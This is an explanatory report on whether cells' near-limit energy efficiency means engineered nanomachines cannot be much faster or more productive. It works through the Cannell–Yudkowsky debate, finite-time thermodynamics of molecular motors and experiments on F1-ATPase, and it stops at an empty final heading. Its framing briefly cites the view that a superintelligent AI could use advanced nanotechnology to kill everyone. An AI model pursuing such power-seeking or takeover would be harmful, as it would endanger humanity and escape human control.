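# Energy efficiency and speed in arguments about the limits of nanotechnology

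## The argument and the four quantities it runs together

Nanotechnology, in the ambitious sense, means building machines from parts a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, with control over where individual atoms go. Engineers have not yet built a general-purpose machine of this kind, but living cells are full of molecular machines. A protein called kinesin carries cargo by walking along fibres inside the cell, and ribosomes assemble proteins by following genetic instructions. People who ask what artificial nanomachines could do therefore tend to start with cells, and then have to decide whether engineers could do much better than evolution.

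That question has come up repeatedly in arguments about artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-safety researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone by default, thinks the room for improvement is enormous and that such an AI could use it. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, describes organisms as "nowhere near the theoretical limits of energy efficiency and material strength".

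Jacob Cannell, a programmer who runs a marketplace for rented graphics processors, took the opposite view in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2023. In a single paragraph on nanotechnology, he wrote that cells "operate directly at thermodynamic efficiency limits," meaning that they copy DNA, and rearrange matter generally, using close to the least energy that physics allows. He argued that thermodynamic efficiency is the dominant constraint on machines that copy themselves at this scale, so no superintelligence will ever build nanotechnology significantly more energy-efficient than biology unless it can rewrite the laws of physics.

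This conclusion is about energy, but readers often take it to mean that no machine could be much faster or more productive than a cell. *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?*, a question on the same forum, presents Cannell's view as the claim that organisms come within a factor of ten of a global maximum "in abilities". His own wording encourages this wider reading. In a follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, he called cells "already pareto optimal nanobots", which sounds like a claim about more than their energy use. Whether the wider conclusion follows depends on how energy efficiency relates to speed, power density and throughput.

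### Ten tonnes of flour

Suppose a bakery needs ten tonnes of flour from a mill ten kilometres away, along a flat road. A bicycle with a trailer carries 100 kilograms and averages 15 kilometres an hour. A lorry carries all ten tonnes and averages 60 kilometres an hour. The figures below are rounded and leave out loading time.

| Quantity | Definition | Unit | Bicycle | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
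| Energy efficiency | Useful work or stored free energy obtained, divided by free energy spent | none (a ratio) | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Speed | Operations completed per second by one machine (here, round trips) | per second | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |
| Power density | Power delivered or consumed per kilogram or per cubic metre (here, delivered per kilogram of rider or engine) | watts per kilogram | 5 | 250 |
| Throughput | Output per second of the whole system, whatever the number of machines | kilograms per second | 0.02 | 8 |

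The bicycle is more energy-efficient than a diesel lorry because a decent chain drive passes about 95% of the pedalling work to the back wheel, whereas the lorry turns perhaps 35% of its fuel's free energy into work at the wheels. At constant temperature this ratio cannot exceed 100%, so the chain drive has little room to improve. The ratio also depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the rider's food instead of the work at the pedals, the bicycle's efficiency drops to roughly 20%, since muscles turn most of the food's energy into heat. The same choice arises with cells, where the input can be a single motor's fuel or the food or sunlight that the whole organism takes in.

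The lorry is ahead on the other three measures, by very different margins. It makes four trips in the time the bicycle makes one. Its engine delivers some fifty times as much power per kilogram as the rider does. A commenter under Cannell's post said that well-trained people can sustain at most about 5 watts per kilogram of body weight for an hour, and a 250-kilowatt engine might weigh a tonne. (In some of Cannell's writing "power density" means watts per square metre of surface, the measure that matters for cooling. Here it means watts per kilogram or per cubic metre.) The lorry's throughput is 400 times the bicycle's, which the bakery could match by hiring 400 cyclists, without making any bicycle faster or more efficient.

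A machine can therefore be close to its limit on one measure and far from it on another. The chain drive is almost perfectly efficient, but 15 kilometres an hour is well below any limit that physics sets on the speed of wheeled vehicles. The baker cannot work out from the drive's efficiency how much flour will arrive by evening.

Cannell separates such measures when he writes about brains. In an earlier post, *Brain Efficiency*, he lists energy efficiency in operations per joule, spatial efficiency in operations per cubic millimetre, and speed as the delay in completing a task. He estimates that the brain is within a factor of ten or so of the energy limit for its size, but that its firing rates and signal speeds are about a million times lower than those of computers. He thinks the slowness is probably a consequence of saving energy. On his figures, an artificial brain with the same number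 of synapses would draw about 10 watts at a thousand cycles a second and about 10 kilowatts at a million. Energy per operation is the same in both cases, but the faster machine needs a thousand times the power and has to shed the extra heat. On these numbers, a minimum energy per operation limits speed only when power or cooling is also limited.

Yudkowsky's side also mixes the quantities. If Anyone Builds It argues that biology is far from physical limits by pointing to aircraft that carry ten thousand times the cargo of the strongest birds at more than ten times the speed of the fastest. This compares load and speed, so birds could still use less energy per kilometre flown, a possibility that a commenter on Cannell's post raised.

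### What a cell spends

**Free energy** is the part of a system's energy that can become work at constant temperature. The sea holds a lot of heat, but a ship at the same temperature as the water cannot run its engines on that heat. Its diesel has free energy because it can burn. Most of the machinery in a cell runs on **ATP**, a molecule that releases free energy when it breaks down.

The natural unit for energies at this scale is **kT**, the scale of thermal energy at temperature T. At body temperature it is about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly the energy of random collisions between molecules in warm water. Hydrolyzing one ATP molecule in a cell releases about 20 kT, or 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

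**Dissipation** is the free energy that a machine loses as heat instead of turning it into work or storing it. A hypothetical motor that uses one ATP (20 kT) per step and does 12 kT of work dissipates the other 8 kT, so its energy efficiency is 12/20, or 0.6. No replacement could do that work with less than 12 kT, so the largest possible saving is 40% of the fuel. This is the kind of hard limit Cannell has in mind.

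That calculation does not involve time. Kinesin takes up to 200 steps a second, according to If Anyone Builds It, and uses one ATP per step, so it consumes about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts at full speed. If the imaginary motor kept the same split of 12 kT and 8 kT, its efficiency would be 0.6 at 2, 200, or 20,000 steps a second. Whether a motor could keep that split at every speed is a separate question that requires more physics.

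### Which limit bites

A **binding constraint** is the limit that stops a system from doing more, so relaxing any other limit does not increase its output. Suppose the mill in the flour example grinds only five tonnes an hour, while the lorry could carry thirty. If the haulier fits an engine that is twice as efficient, the fuel bill halves but the bakery gets no more flour, because the mill is the binding constraint. Now suppose the mill is fast but the government rations diesel. Fuel is then the binding constraint, and the same new engine doubles the deliveries. The lorry's efficiency is the same in both cases, so one cannot tell from that figure alone whether improving it would increase deliveries.

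The **Pareto frontier** is the set of designs that nobody can improve on one measure without making them worse on another. Cannell defines it in essentially this way in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*. *Pareto optimal fronts of kinetic proofreading* (2022) gives a formal version for two measures, the speed and accuracy of molecular copying. A combination of speed and error rate is on the frontier if no other feasible combination is at least as fast and at least as accurate.

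With efficiency and speed as the two axes, imagine that only three motors are possible:

- Motor A has an efficiency of 0.9 and takes 10 steps a second.
- Motor B has an efficiency of 0.5 and takes 100 steps a second.
- Motor C has an efficiency of 0.4 and takes 50 steps a second.

A and B are both on the frontier, but C is not, because B beats it on both counts. A is therefore Pareto optimal even though B is ten times as fast. A machine is Pareto optimal if any gain over it on one axis requires a loss on another. The gain could still be large, and the loss could be one that a designer would accept.

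Real motors also appear on charts of this kind. *Dynamic and thermodynamic bounds for collective motor-driven transport* (2022) includes measurements of velocity and efficiency for myosin, the motor protein of muscle, from several animal tissues, and cites theoretical work in which high velocity and high efficiency exclude each other. The steam engine in *Universal Pareto fronts and trade-off relations in multi-objective optimization of thermal machines* (2026) is the extreme case, approaching its maximum efficiency only as its power falls to zero. But in the model behind *A general efficiency relation for molecular machines* (2022), the trade-off between energy efficiency and time efficiency weakens as each unit of fuel supplies more free energy, until a machine can come close to the maximum of both.

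A frontier also depends on what one holds fixed. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review of the field, cites findings that DNA copying and protein synthesis lie near the frontier for speed and accuracy. That is decent evidence that evolution finds good compromises. But that frontier holds for a given driving force and given energy differences between right and wrong letters, and a designer who could change either would have a different frontier. Cannell describes something similar in the history of video games, where programmers soon got everything they could out of each generation of hardware, and the next generation then partly reset the frontier.

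### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the wider argument goes like this:

1. Cells carry out their basic operations, such as copying DNA and moving matter around, for close to the least free energy that physics allows.
2. No designer can get below that minimum.
3. Therefore no designed nanomachine can use much less energy per operation than a cell does.
4. **(The missing premise)** Energy per operation is the binding constraint on what a nanomachine does: how fast it works, how much power it handles and how much it produces.
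5. Therefore no designed nanomachine can be much faster or more productive than a cell.

Cannell's stated conclusion is step 3, which follows from the two claims before it. Readers tend to take away step 5, which also requires step 4. Cannell touches on this missing premise in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, where he states that thermodynamic efficiency is "the dominant constraint" for nanoscale replicators, but he gives no argument for it. *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* reproduces an even shorter version of his case. There he starts from the Landauer limit (the minimum heat, kT ln 2, that erasing one bit of information releases) and argues that cells operate close to that limit "and thus are pareto-optimal practical nanobots". That inference also requires step 4, which he does not state in this version.

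If the premise were true, a cell would resemble the haulier with rationed diesel. It would use all of a fixed supply of free energy on operations that already need about as little energy as they can, so it could produce more only if they needed even less. A designed machine would be limited to the same supply. The premise would be false if something else limited the cell's rate of production, such as a slow chemical step, a scarce nutrient or a shortage of room on a membrane, or if a designed machine could draw more power than a cell does and get rid of the heat.

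These are questions of fact, and the answers may differ from one machine to another. This report tests the premise against four biological cases: the rotary motor that makes ATP, metabolism that gives up energy for speed, a bacterium copying itself, and photosynthesis. It also tests the premise against designs that engineers have proposed for machines faster than anything in a cell.

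## What thermodynamics says about speed

The wider argument depends on a link between energy per operation and operations per second. The second law of thermodynamics is the obvious place to look for one. It caps the energy efficiency of any constant-temperature machine at 1, and a motor reaches that cap only by running infinitely slowly, so there is some trade-off between efficiency and speed. **Finite-time thermodynamics**, the study of what machines can do in a limited time, is used to calculate how much efficiency a machine must lose to run faster.

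### A motor pulling a load

Imagine a motor that walks along a track against a load, as kinesin does when it drags cargo along a fibre. The heavier the load, the slower the motor walks, and at some load F₀ it stops. This is its **stall** load. The simplest assumption is that speed falls in a straight line as the load F rises:

v = μ(F₀ − F)

Here v is in metres per second, and dividing it by the step length gives steps per second. The **mobility**, μ, is how much speed the motor gains for each newton the load is below the stall force.

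The line is straight because a machine this small has almost no momentum compared with the drag of the water around it. It stops as soon as nothing pushes it, and its speed is proportional to the net force. Schmiedl and Seifert (2008), in *Efficiency of molecular motors at maximum power*, derived the same law for a motor that moves in discrete steps, if the fuel supplies much less than kT per step. ATP supplies about 20 kT, so the straight line is only a starting point for describing real motors.

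A tightly coupled motor takes exactly one step for each unit of fuel it burns. If a unit of fuel supplies free energy E and a step has length d, the motor does work F × d per step against a load F. This work can't exceed E, so the motor stalls at a load of F₀ = E/d. Kinesin takes 8-nanometre steps, and each ATP supplies 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so a tightly coupled kinesin would stall at about 11 piconewtons (trillionths of a newton). If it burned some ATP without stepping, it would stall at a smaller load.

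Efficiency is the work per step divided by the fuel energy per step. That is Fd/E, or

η = F/F₀

Power is force times speed, so P = μF(F₀ − F). Writing F as ηF₀ turns this into P = μF₀² × η(1 − η). The product η(1 − η) peaks at η = ½, where it equals ¼. The maximum power is therefore P_max = μF₀²/4, and at any other load

P = 4η(1 − η)P_max

| Efficiency | Speed, as a share of unloaded speed | Power, as a share of maximum |
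|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 4% |

Going from 90% to 99% efficiency reduces this motor's speed by nine-tenths, so the idea that efficient machines are slow is partly true. But the same tradeoff means that high efficiency is not evidence that a motor is near its performance limit. If a biologist found a motor of this kind running at 99% efficiency, they should conclude that it could deliver about 25 times as much power with a lighter load.

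### What sets the top speed

Every power in that table is a fraction of P_max, which equals μF₀²/4. The fuel energy and the step length fix F₀, but not the mobility μ. The second law requires only that μ is not negative, since otherwise the motor would move against the net driving force without any energy input. A motor with a thousand times the mobility, working against the same load, has the same efficiency and a thousand times the speed and power.

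The same holds for individual steps. A **rate constant** is the number that sets how fast a step runs under given conditions. Every forward step has a possible reverse, and thermodynamics ties the two rates together:

forward rate / backward rate = e^(dissipation per step / kT)

For a step that dissipates 5 kT, the ratio of forward to backward steps is e⁵, or about 148. One motor might step forward 148 times a second and backward once, while another might step forward 148,000 times and backward 1,000 times. Both dissipate the same energy per net step, but the second is a thousand times faster. Aidan Brown and David Sivak write in their review, *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines*, that the relation between dissipation and this ratio "does not fix the absolute rates".

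Those rates depend on the route between one state and the next. To take a step, the motor has to pass through a strained, higher-energy arrangement of its atoms, and it crosses this energy barrier only when random collisions supply enough energy. Van den Broeck, Kumar and Lindenberg (2012), in *Efficiency of isothermal molecular machines at maximum power*, use the standard formula, in which the rate is proportional to e^(−barrier height/kT). Lowering the barrier by 6.9 kT makes steps in both directions about a thousand times more frequent. The energies at the start and end of the step don't change, so the work and dissipation per step stay the same.

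Even when its energy barriers are fixed, a motor can run faster on the same energy if more of that energy drives its slower steps. Brown and Sivak describe a two-stage cycle in which free energy speeds up the forward transitions. Suppose one stage is naturally 10,000 times slower than the other, and the cycle has 20 kT to drive both. With an even split of 10 kT each, the slow stage limits the cycle's speed. Their formula for the best split gives about 14.6 kT to the slow stage and 5.4 kT to the fast one, which makes the cycle roughly 50 times faster than the even split does.

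Friction would limit a motor's speed even without energy barriers, but a rough estimate puts kinesin far below that limit. A ball 10 nanometres across, about the size of the motor, has a drag coefficient of about 9.4 × 10⁻¹¹ newton-seconds per metre in water. If this drag were the only obstacle, a motor with the 11-piconewton stall load from above could pull half that load at nearly 6 centimetres a second, or about seven million steps a second. Brown and Sivak give kinesin's speed outside the cell as about 100 steps a second.

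Seven million is not a realistic target, because a real motor also has to wait for ATP to arrive, react and change the motor's shape. Cargo adds drag as well, and some measurements put the viscosity inside cells at a million times that of water. The effective viscosity for kinesin must be far below the highest figures, since it walks at about 2,000 nanometres a second inside cells and only 800 outside them. But the drag of water on the motor itself explains almost none of kinesin's slowness. The delays come from its particular chemistry and moving parts, which another design might not share.

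A recent result has the same structure. Zhai and Dong (2025), in *Power-Efficiency Constraint for Chemical Motors*, modelled a rotor that resembles the membrane part of the cell's ATP-making motor. Ions bind to the rotor where they are plentiful and leave where they are scarce, which turns it. For small differences in chemical potential (the free energy per ion), they derived

P < 4P_max η(1 − η)

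This is the curve from the simple motor, now an upper bound across different rotation speeds and strengths of the rotor's internal electric attraction. Results from 10,000 random combinations of speed and strength agreed well with the bound.

The maximum power, P_max, depends on the rotor's friction and on its relaxation time, the time a binding site takes to settle into balance with its surroundings, so the bound doesn't set an absolute maximum speed. In the paper's numerical example, the maximum power is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ kT per relaxation time. If an engineer could cut both the friction and the relaxation time to a tenth, the maximum power would rise tenfold and the motor would still reach it at 50% efficiency.

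### Jacobi's battery and the power station

Van den Broeck and colleagues trace the 50% figure to Moritz von Jacobi, who realised around 1840 that an electrical source delivers the most power when the load's resistance equals the source's internal resistance. Half the energy then heats the source.

A 12-volt battery with an internal resistance of 1 ohm delivers at most 36 watts, to a 1-ohm load, at 50% efficiency. With half the internal resistance, it delivers at most 72 watts, to a half-ohm load, also at 50% efficiency. Jacobi's result gives the efficiency at maximum power, but the maximum power itself depends on the battery.

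Heat engines have their own version. The second law limits an engine that runs between a hot temperature T_h and a cold temperature T_c to the Carnot efficiency, 1 − T_c/T_h, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Only an infinitely slow engine reaches it, because heat needs a temperature difference to flow at any speed. In 1975 the physicists F. L. Curzon and B. Ahlborn considered an engine in which heat takes time to get in and out but everything else works perfectly. At maximum power, its efficiency is

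η = 1 − √(T_c/T_h)

Others had derived this formula earlier, the first in 1929, but Curzon and Ahlborn's paper made it famous. At the coal-fired West Thurrock power station in England, the hot side ran at 565 °C and the cold side at 25 °C. The Carnot limit for those temperatures is 64%, the Curzon–Ahlborn formula gives 40%, and the station's actual efficiency was 36%.

An engine that runs below its maximum power can exceed the efficiency the formula gives. Canada's CANDU nuclear plants, for example, reach 30% where the formula gives 28%. The formula contains only temperatures. If engineers doubled the rate at which heat could cross into and out of the engine at a given temperature difference, the maximum power would double, but the efficiency at that power would stay the same.

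### When full power is also efficient

A motor at full power wastes half its fuel if its speed changes linearly with load, but motors that run on ATP need not follow this relationship.

Consider a tightly coupled motor that gets 20 kT from each unit of fuel. Let f be the work it does per step, in units of kT, so that each step dissipates 20 − f. Suppose that the load leaves the forward rate alone, at k steps a second, and only makes backward steps more common. The rule for the ratio of the two rates then fixes the backward rate at k × e^−(20−f). The motor's net speed is k(1 − e^−(20−f)) steps a second, and its power, in kT per second, is

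P = k × f(1 − e^−(20−f))

A heavier load increases the work done in each step but also the share of steps that go backward. Power is greatest when e^(20−f) = 1 + f, which gives f ≈ 17.1. At that load the motor is about 86% efficient and still moves at 94% of its unloaded speed.

| Efficiency | Work per step | Speed, as a share of unloaded speed | Power, as a share of maximum | Same for the straight-line motor |
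|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 kT | over 99.9% | 62% | 100% |
| 0.86 | 17.1 kT | 94% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 18 kT | 86% | 96% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 kT | 18% | 22% | 4% |

Running this motor at 50% efficiency to get more power would instead reduce its power by more than a third. Its speed drops sharply only in the last few kT before stall. "Efficient means slow" is therefore a poor guide even to a single motor under different loads. The rate k multiplies every power in the table, so here too thermodynamics does not set the absolute speed.

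This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the load doesn't change the forward rate. Whether that is true depends on where the top of the energy hill lies along the step, which physicists describe with the **load distribution factor**, δ. It is 0 if the top is at the very start of the step and 1 if it is at the very end. A motor has to climb only as far as the top, then falls the rest of the way. If the top comes early, the motor does almost none of its work against the load before reaching it, so the load barely slows the motor. If the top comes late, the motor has to do nearly all of that work first.

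Suppose two motors use the same 20 kT of fuel energy per step and walk equally fast without a load, but one has δ = 0 and the other has δ = 1. At half the stall load, both are 50% efficient, but the first walks about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as fast. The second reaches its maximum power at a very light load, where it does only about 1 kT of work per step and is 5% efficient.

Schmiedl and Seifert worked out what happens between the two extremes. When the fuel supplies much less than kT per step, efficiency at maximum power is always one half, wherever the top of the hill lies. With more energetic fuel, an earlier top gives both a higher maximum power and a higher efficiency at that power. They also found that if the top lies in the first half of the step, more energetic fuel can raise the motor's efficiency at maximum power, which surprised them because one would usually expect harder driving to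 waste more.

Van den Broeck and colleagues then derived upper and lower bounds. In their model of a motor crossing high hills, efficiency at maximum power never exceeds one half if the top of the hill lies past the midpoint. If the top lies before the midpoint, this efficiency first rises as the motor moves away from equilibrium and later falls. At δ = 0.1, it peaks at 69%. To reach 90%, the motor needs δ = 0.016 and, on their figures, roughly 57 kT of fuel per step, nearly the energy of three ATP molecules. They also point out that many motors can run in reverse. Such a motor can't exceed one half in both directions, because a top that comes early in one direction comes late in the other.

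*Bounds and phase diagram of efficiency at maximum power for tight-coupling molecular motors* (Tu, 2012) expresses the limits in terms of fuel energy, which is more convenient because an experimenter can know it in advance. For a 20 kT fuel, efficiency at maximum power lies between about 5% and 86%, the two extremes worked out above. The efficiency exceeds 50% only if δ is below about 0.1.

Tu notes that several experiments on kinesin and myosin found values of δ below 0.1. He suggests that natural selection favoured motors that could exceed an efficiency of one half, because those that wasted most of their fuel would tend to die out. The evidence for this is thin. Another analysis of kinesin, cited by Tu and by Schmiedl and Seifert, put δ between about 0.3 and 0.65. Brown and Sivak also report that kinesin dissipates most of its fuel energy under the conditions found in cells, so at least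 one such motor has survived natural selection.

Real motors can also leak, burning fuel without making a useful step. A leaky motor still burns fuel at its stall load, where it does no work, so its efficiency there is 0 instead of approaching 1. Challis and Jack (2013), in *Energy Transfer in a Molecular Motor in Kramers' Regime*, calculated that faster leaks lower the efficiency at maximum power. In their model, that efficiency can't exceed one half if the hill is symmetric. Schmiedl and Seifert added backward steps that use up ATP and fitted the result roughly to data on myosin. The fit put the tops of the hills very early in the step (at 0.004 and 0.024 of its length), but the efficiency at maximum power was only about 18%. Moving the tops to the very start would have raised it only to 31%. The 86% figure is therefore what a leak-free motor of this type could reach, and it shouldn't be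 expected of every motor in a cell.

### Speed and unsteadiness

A more general result does put efficiency and speed into one inequality. Molecular motors move unevenly, since they pause and sometimes step backward. If a hundred identical motors set off together, they gradually spread out along the track. The diffusion coefficient, D, measures how quickly they spread. Pietzonka, Barato and Seifert (2016), in *Universal bound on the efficiency of molecular motors*, showed that

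η ≤ 1 / (1 + v·kT/(D·F))

Under an earlier theorem, the thermodynamic uncertainty relation, a motor moving steadily at speed v with diffusion coefficient D dissipates at least kT × v²/D joules a second. The motor's useful power is Fv, and its efficiency is Fv divided by the sum of Fv and the dissipation. Substituting the minimum dissipation into that fraction gives the bound.

The result holds for almost any motor that runs steadily at a fixed temperature, including teams of motors that pull a single cargo. Experimenters can use it without knowing the motor's internal mechanism. *Stochastic thermodynamics* (2017) applies it to published measurements of kinesin and finds that, against a load of 2 piconewtons with plentiful ATP, the motor can be at most 45% efficient. The true figure must be lower. Pulling against 2 piconewtons over an 8-nanometre step takes 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about 19% of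 the energy in one ATP, so a kinesin that uses one ATP per step can be at most about 19% efficient at that load.

The bound is tighter for the 20 kT motor with δ = 0, which achieves 86% efficiency at maximum power, where the formula allows up to 91%. Other machines fall well short of the limit; for example, *Flow of Energy and Information in Molecular Machines* (2024) cites a simulated artificial motor that dissipates significantly more than the minimum for its speed and steadiness.

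The bound doesn't limit speed itself, because v and D appear in it only as a ratio. If a designer made every transition in a motor a thousand times faster, the motor would walk a thousand times faster and the spread between identical motors would also grow a thousand times faster, so the ratio and the permitted efficiency would stay the same. The bound does mean that a motor can't be highly efficient if it is very steady for its speed and pulls only a light load. This would apply to an engineered motor as much as to kinesin.

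The uncertainty relation also sets a minimum dissipation for a given accuracy, and that minimum doesn't depend on time either. Brown and Sivak calculate that a motor must dissipate at least 20,000 kT in total to cover a distance with a typical error of 1%. That is the energy of about 1,000 ATP molecules.

The fuel used per second, by contrast, does depend on speed. Pietzonka and colleagues turn their bound into a minimum rate of fuel consumption for a motor that runs on ATP:

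ATP per second ≥ (F + v·kT/D) × v/E

With the same load and the same ratio of v to D, a motor that walks ten times as fast therefore has a minimum rate of ATP consumption ten times as high. If a cell could supply only a fixed amount of ATP each second, the inequality would limit the motor's speed.

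## The rotary motor that makes ATP

ATP synthase is probably the best biological example for the view that cells run at physical limits. This enzyme makes most of the ATP in nearly all organisms, and experiments on its catalytic part have repeatedly found an efficiency close to 100%. If a motor at its energy limit also had to be near its speed limit, ATP synthase should be near its speed limit.

The enzyme consists of two motors on one shaft. Fo sits in a membrane, where protons turn it as they flow through. F1 sticks out of the membrane and uses the rotation to join ADP and phosphate into ATP. F1 can also run backward. If experimenters detach it from Fo and supply it with ATP, it breaks the ATP down and turns the shaft the other way. Most efficiency measurements come from F1 running backward on its own.

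F1 is a ring of six proteins around a central shaft. Three of the proteins each break down one ATP molecule per turn, so each ATP turns the shaft by 120°. *How Does F1-ATPase Generate Torque?* (Noji and Ueno, 2022) divides this step into two movements. The shaft turns 80° when an ATP molecule binds, pauses while the motor splits an ATP and releases phosphate, and then turns the last 40°.

### Where the 100% comes from

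Work is torque multiplied by the angle turned in radians, so a torque of 1 piconewton-nanometre (pN·nm) does 10⁻²¹ joules of work per radian. One ATP supplies 20 kT in a cell, which is 86 pN·nm. F1 turns 120°, or 2.09 radians, per ATP, so if it wasted no energy it could produce a torque of about 41 pN·nm.

In *F1-ATPase Is a Highly Efficient Molecular Motor that Rotates with Discrete 120° Steps*, Yasuda, Noji and colleagues (1998) tested this by fixing F1 to glass and attaching a long protein filament to its shaft. They watched the filament rotate in water and calculated the torque from the filament's speed and drag. For a 2-micrometre filament, the standard formula gives a drag of about 6.9 pN·nm for each radian per second, so a torque of 40 pN·nm turns it slightly less than once a second. The work per step stayed about the same over a wide range of loads and was close to the free energy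 of one ATP. Noji and Ueno put the work per step at 80 pN·nm.

F1's top speed is about 130 turns a second, so the filament had slowed the motor to less than 1% of that speed. All the work ended up as heat in the water, so the result measures efficiency only if turning the filament counts as useful.

Toyabe, Watanabe-Nakayama and colleagues (2011), in *Thermodynamic efficiency and mechanochemical coupling of F1-ATPase*, avoided that problem by applying an external torque against the motor. They found that the most work F1 could do in a 120° step nearly equalled the free energy of one ATP. F1 reaches this maximum only at stall, and a leaky motor would have had a lower maximum. Saita, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Simple mechanism whereby the F1-ATPase motor rotates with near-perfect chemomechanical energy conversion*, found that the conversion stayed close to perfect when the free energy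 of ATP changed.

When researchers report "nearly 100%" efficiency for a moving motor, they mean something slightly different. Toyabe, Okamoto and colleagues (2010), in *Nonequilibrium energetics of a single F1-ATPase molecule*, attached a pair of plastic beads about 0.3 micrometres across to the shaft and used a rotating electric field to push against the motor. A torque of 17.7 pN·nm cut the motor's speed from 5.08 to 2.58 turns a second. At that torque, F1 did about 37 pN·nm of work per step, while each ATP supplied 72 to 78 pN·nm. So F1 was about 50% efficient at half its unloaded speed, as the straight-line motor in the previous section would be.

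The other half of the energy went into dragging the beads through water. The researchers calculated this heat from the beads' fluctuations and added it to the work, and the total nearly matched the energy of one ATP under every condition they tried. They argue that another device in place of the beads could have captured this energy, since the motor had already passed it on. That seems reasonable, but the 100% figure then describes only losses inside F1, and the useful work in this experiment was still half of the ATP's energy.

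In a later experiment, *Single molecule thermodynamics of ATP synthesis by F1-ATPase*, Toyabe and Muneyuki (2012) used a stronger torque to force F1 to turn in the direction that makes ATP, which is the direction that matters most in cells. After subtracting the energy that the beads lost to the water, they found that the energy reaching the motor was about equal to the free energy stored in one ATP. This held at speeds as high as 50 turns a second. The complete enzyme from the same kind of bacterium, driven by protons at room temperature, turns only 3 or 4 times a second.

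This is the best evidence that F1 can be efficient at speed, but it has two weaknesses. At 50 turns a second, the beads' drag uses about 49 kT per step by the paper's figures, while making an ATP takes roughly 18 kT, so a 10% error in the drag would equal about a quarter of the energy needed to make an ATP. The researchers also assumed that every forced 120° step makes one ATP. An earlier experiment with magnets, at 10 turns a second, implied that some steps make none, perhaps because the magnets pulled hard enough to make the mechanism slip.

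| What F1 was doing | Turns per second | Energy per 120° step | Near stall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragging a 2-micrometre filament | about 1 | about 80 pN·nm, all of it into drag | yes |
| Balancing an external torque | 0 | up to nearly all the energy of one ATP | at stall |
| Turning beads against half its stall torque | 2.6 | 37 pN·nm of useful work, the rest into drag | no |
| Making ATP under a strong external torque | up to 50 | stores nearly all the work that reaches it | no |
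| Turning a tiny gold bead | 130 | almost no useful work | no |

### What sets the speed

The result in the last row comes from Kazuhiko Kinosita's group, which published it in 2001. His lecture slides on the Nobel Prize website give 130 turns a second for an F1 with plenty of ATP and a gold bead only 40 nanometres across. That is 390 ATP molecules a second, or about 2.6 milliseconds for each 120° step.

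The shaft is still for most of that time. Within a step it turns at more than 100,000 revolutions a minute, according to the slides, and at that rate it would cover 120° in 0.2 milliseconds. Most of the remaining time is taken up by two chemical reactions of about a millisecond each, both in the pause between the 80° and 40° movements. One reaction splits ATP. The other is probably the release of phosphate, which drives the last 40°, as Adachi, Oiwa and colleagues (2007) found in *Coupling of rotation and catalysis in F1-ATPase revealed by single-molecule imaging and manipulation*.

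If the gold bead's centre is 20 nanometres from the axis, pulling it through water at 100,000 revolutions a minute takes about 8 pN·nm per step, a tenth of the energy the ATP supplies. The rest becomes heat and doesn't make the reactions any faster.

Toyabe and Okamoto's 2010 experiment varied the motor's speed and the free energy per ATP separately. When the researchers raised the concentrations of ATP and ADP together, the free energy per ATP stayed the same but the motor sped up, because ATP reached it sooner. They then held the ATP concentration constant and lowered the concentrations of ADP and phosphate. This raised the free energy per ATP by nearly half, to between 109 and 115 pN·nm, but hardly changed the average speed.

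Despite the second result, extra energy may sometimes speed up a motor. As *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* explains, changing a molecule's concentration directly affects only the steps in which that molecule binds. With less ADP and phosphate present, they rebind to the motor less often, but this doesn't speed up a slow step elsewhere. But the free energy per ATP alone was not enough to predict the motor's speed in either test.

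Changes to the motor can also alter its speed without changing its fuel. Noji and Ueno describe a version of F1 that splits ATP much more slowly because one amino acid has been replaced in each of the three proteins that break down ATP. Temperature also affects speed. One step near the ATP-binding pause becomes 6 to 19 times faster when the temperature rises by 10 °C, although kT rises by only about 3%. F1 motors from different species typically break down 100 to 1,000 ATP molecules a second.

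Two slow reactions limit F1's speed when ATP is plentiful and the load is light. When ATP is scarce, the motor is limited by the wait for the next molecule. Drag also matters when a large bead or filament is attached. None of these limits is a minimum energy requirement for each step.

### Power per kilogram

F1's ring and shaft together have a mass of about 350,000 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom), or 5.8 × 10⁻²² kilograms. A tempting way to estimate its power density is to multiply its highest torque by its highest speed:

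40 pN·nm × 2π × 130 per second ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts

Dividing by the mass gives about 56 kilowatts per kilogram, more than 200 times the lorry engine's figure. F1 can't deliver this much power, because it produces 40 pN·nm only at stall and reaches 130 turns a second only with almost no load. That power is about equal to the rate at which F1 takes free energy from ATP at top speed, so delivering it would require perfect efficiency when the motor is doing almost no useful work.

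The maximum power depends on how speed falls as the load rises. If speed falls linearly, the maximum is a quarter of the product, or 14 kilowatts per kilogram. If F1 behaved like the best 20 kT motor in the previous section, which keeps 94% of its speed at 86% efficiency, it would deliver about 45 kilowatts per kilogram. Neither curve was measured on F1 at full speed, so we can only say that its peak power is probably in the tens of kilowatts per kilogram.

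Power per kilogram is lower at the speeds and loads used in the experiments. The motor that turned beads against 17.7 pN·nm delivered about 0.5 kilowatts per kilogram of F1, mostly because the beads kept it slow. The complete enzyme, at 3 or 4 turns a second, stores about 1.5 kilowatts per kilogram of F1 as ATP, and less if one includes the mass of Fo. Under Toyabe and Muneyuki's external torque, F1 would store about 20 kilowatts per kilogram at 50 turns a second if every step made an ATP. The highest of these figures is about 40 times the lowest, yet F1 itself wasted little energy in all three cases.

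They also apply to single motors surrounded by water. A solid kilogram of F1 running at top speed would need 56 kilowatts of power from ATP, and without cooling, the heat would warm it by more than 10 °C a second. Fuel supply and cooling could well become the limiting factors for motors packed that densely.

### Can a motor be both efficient and fast?

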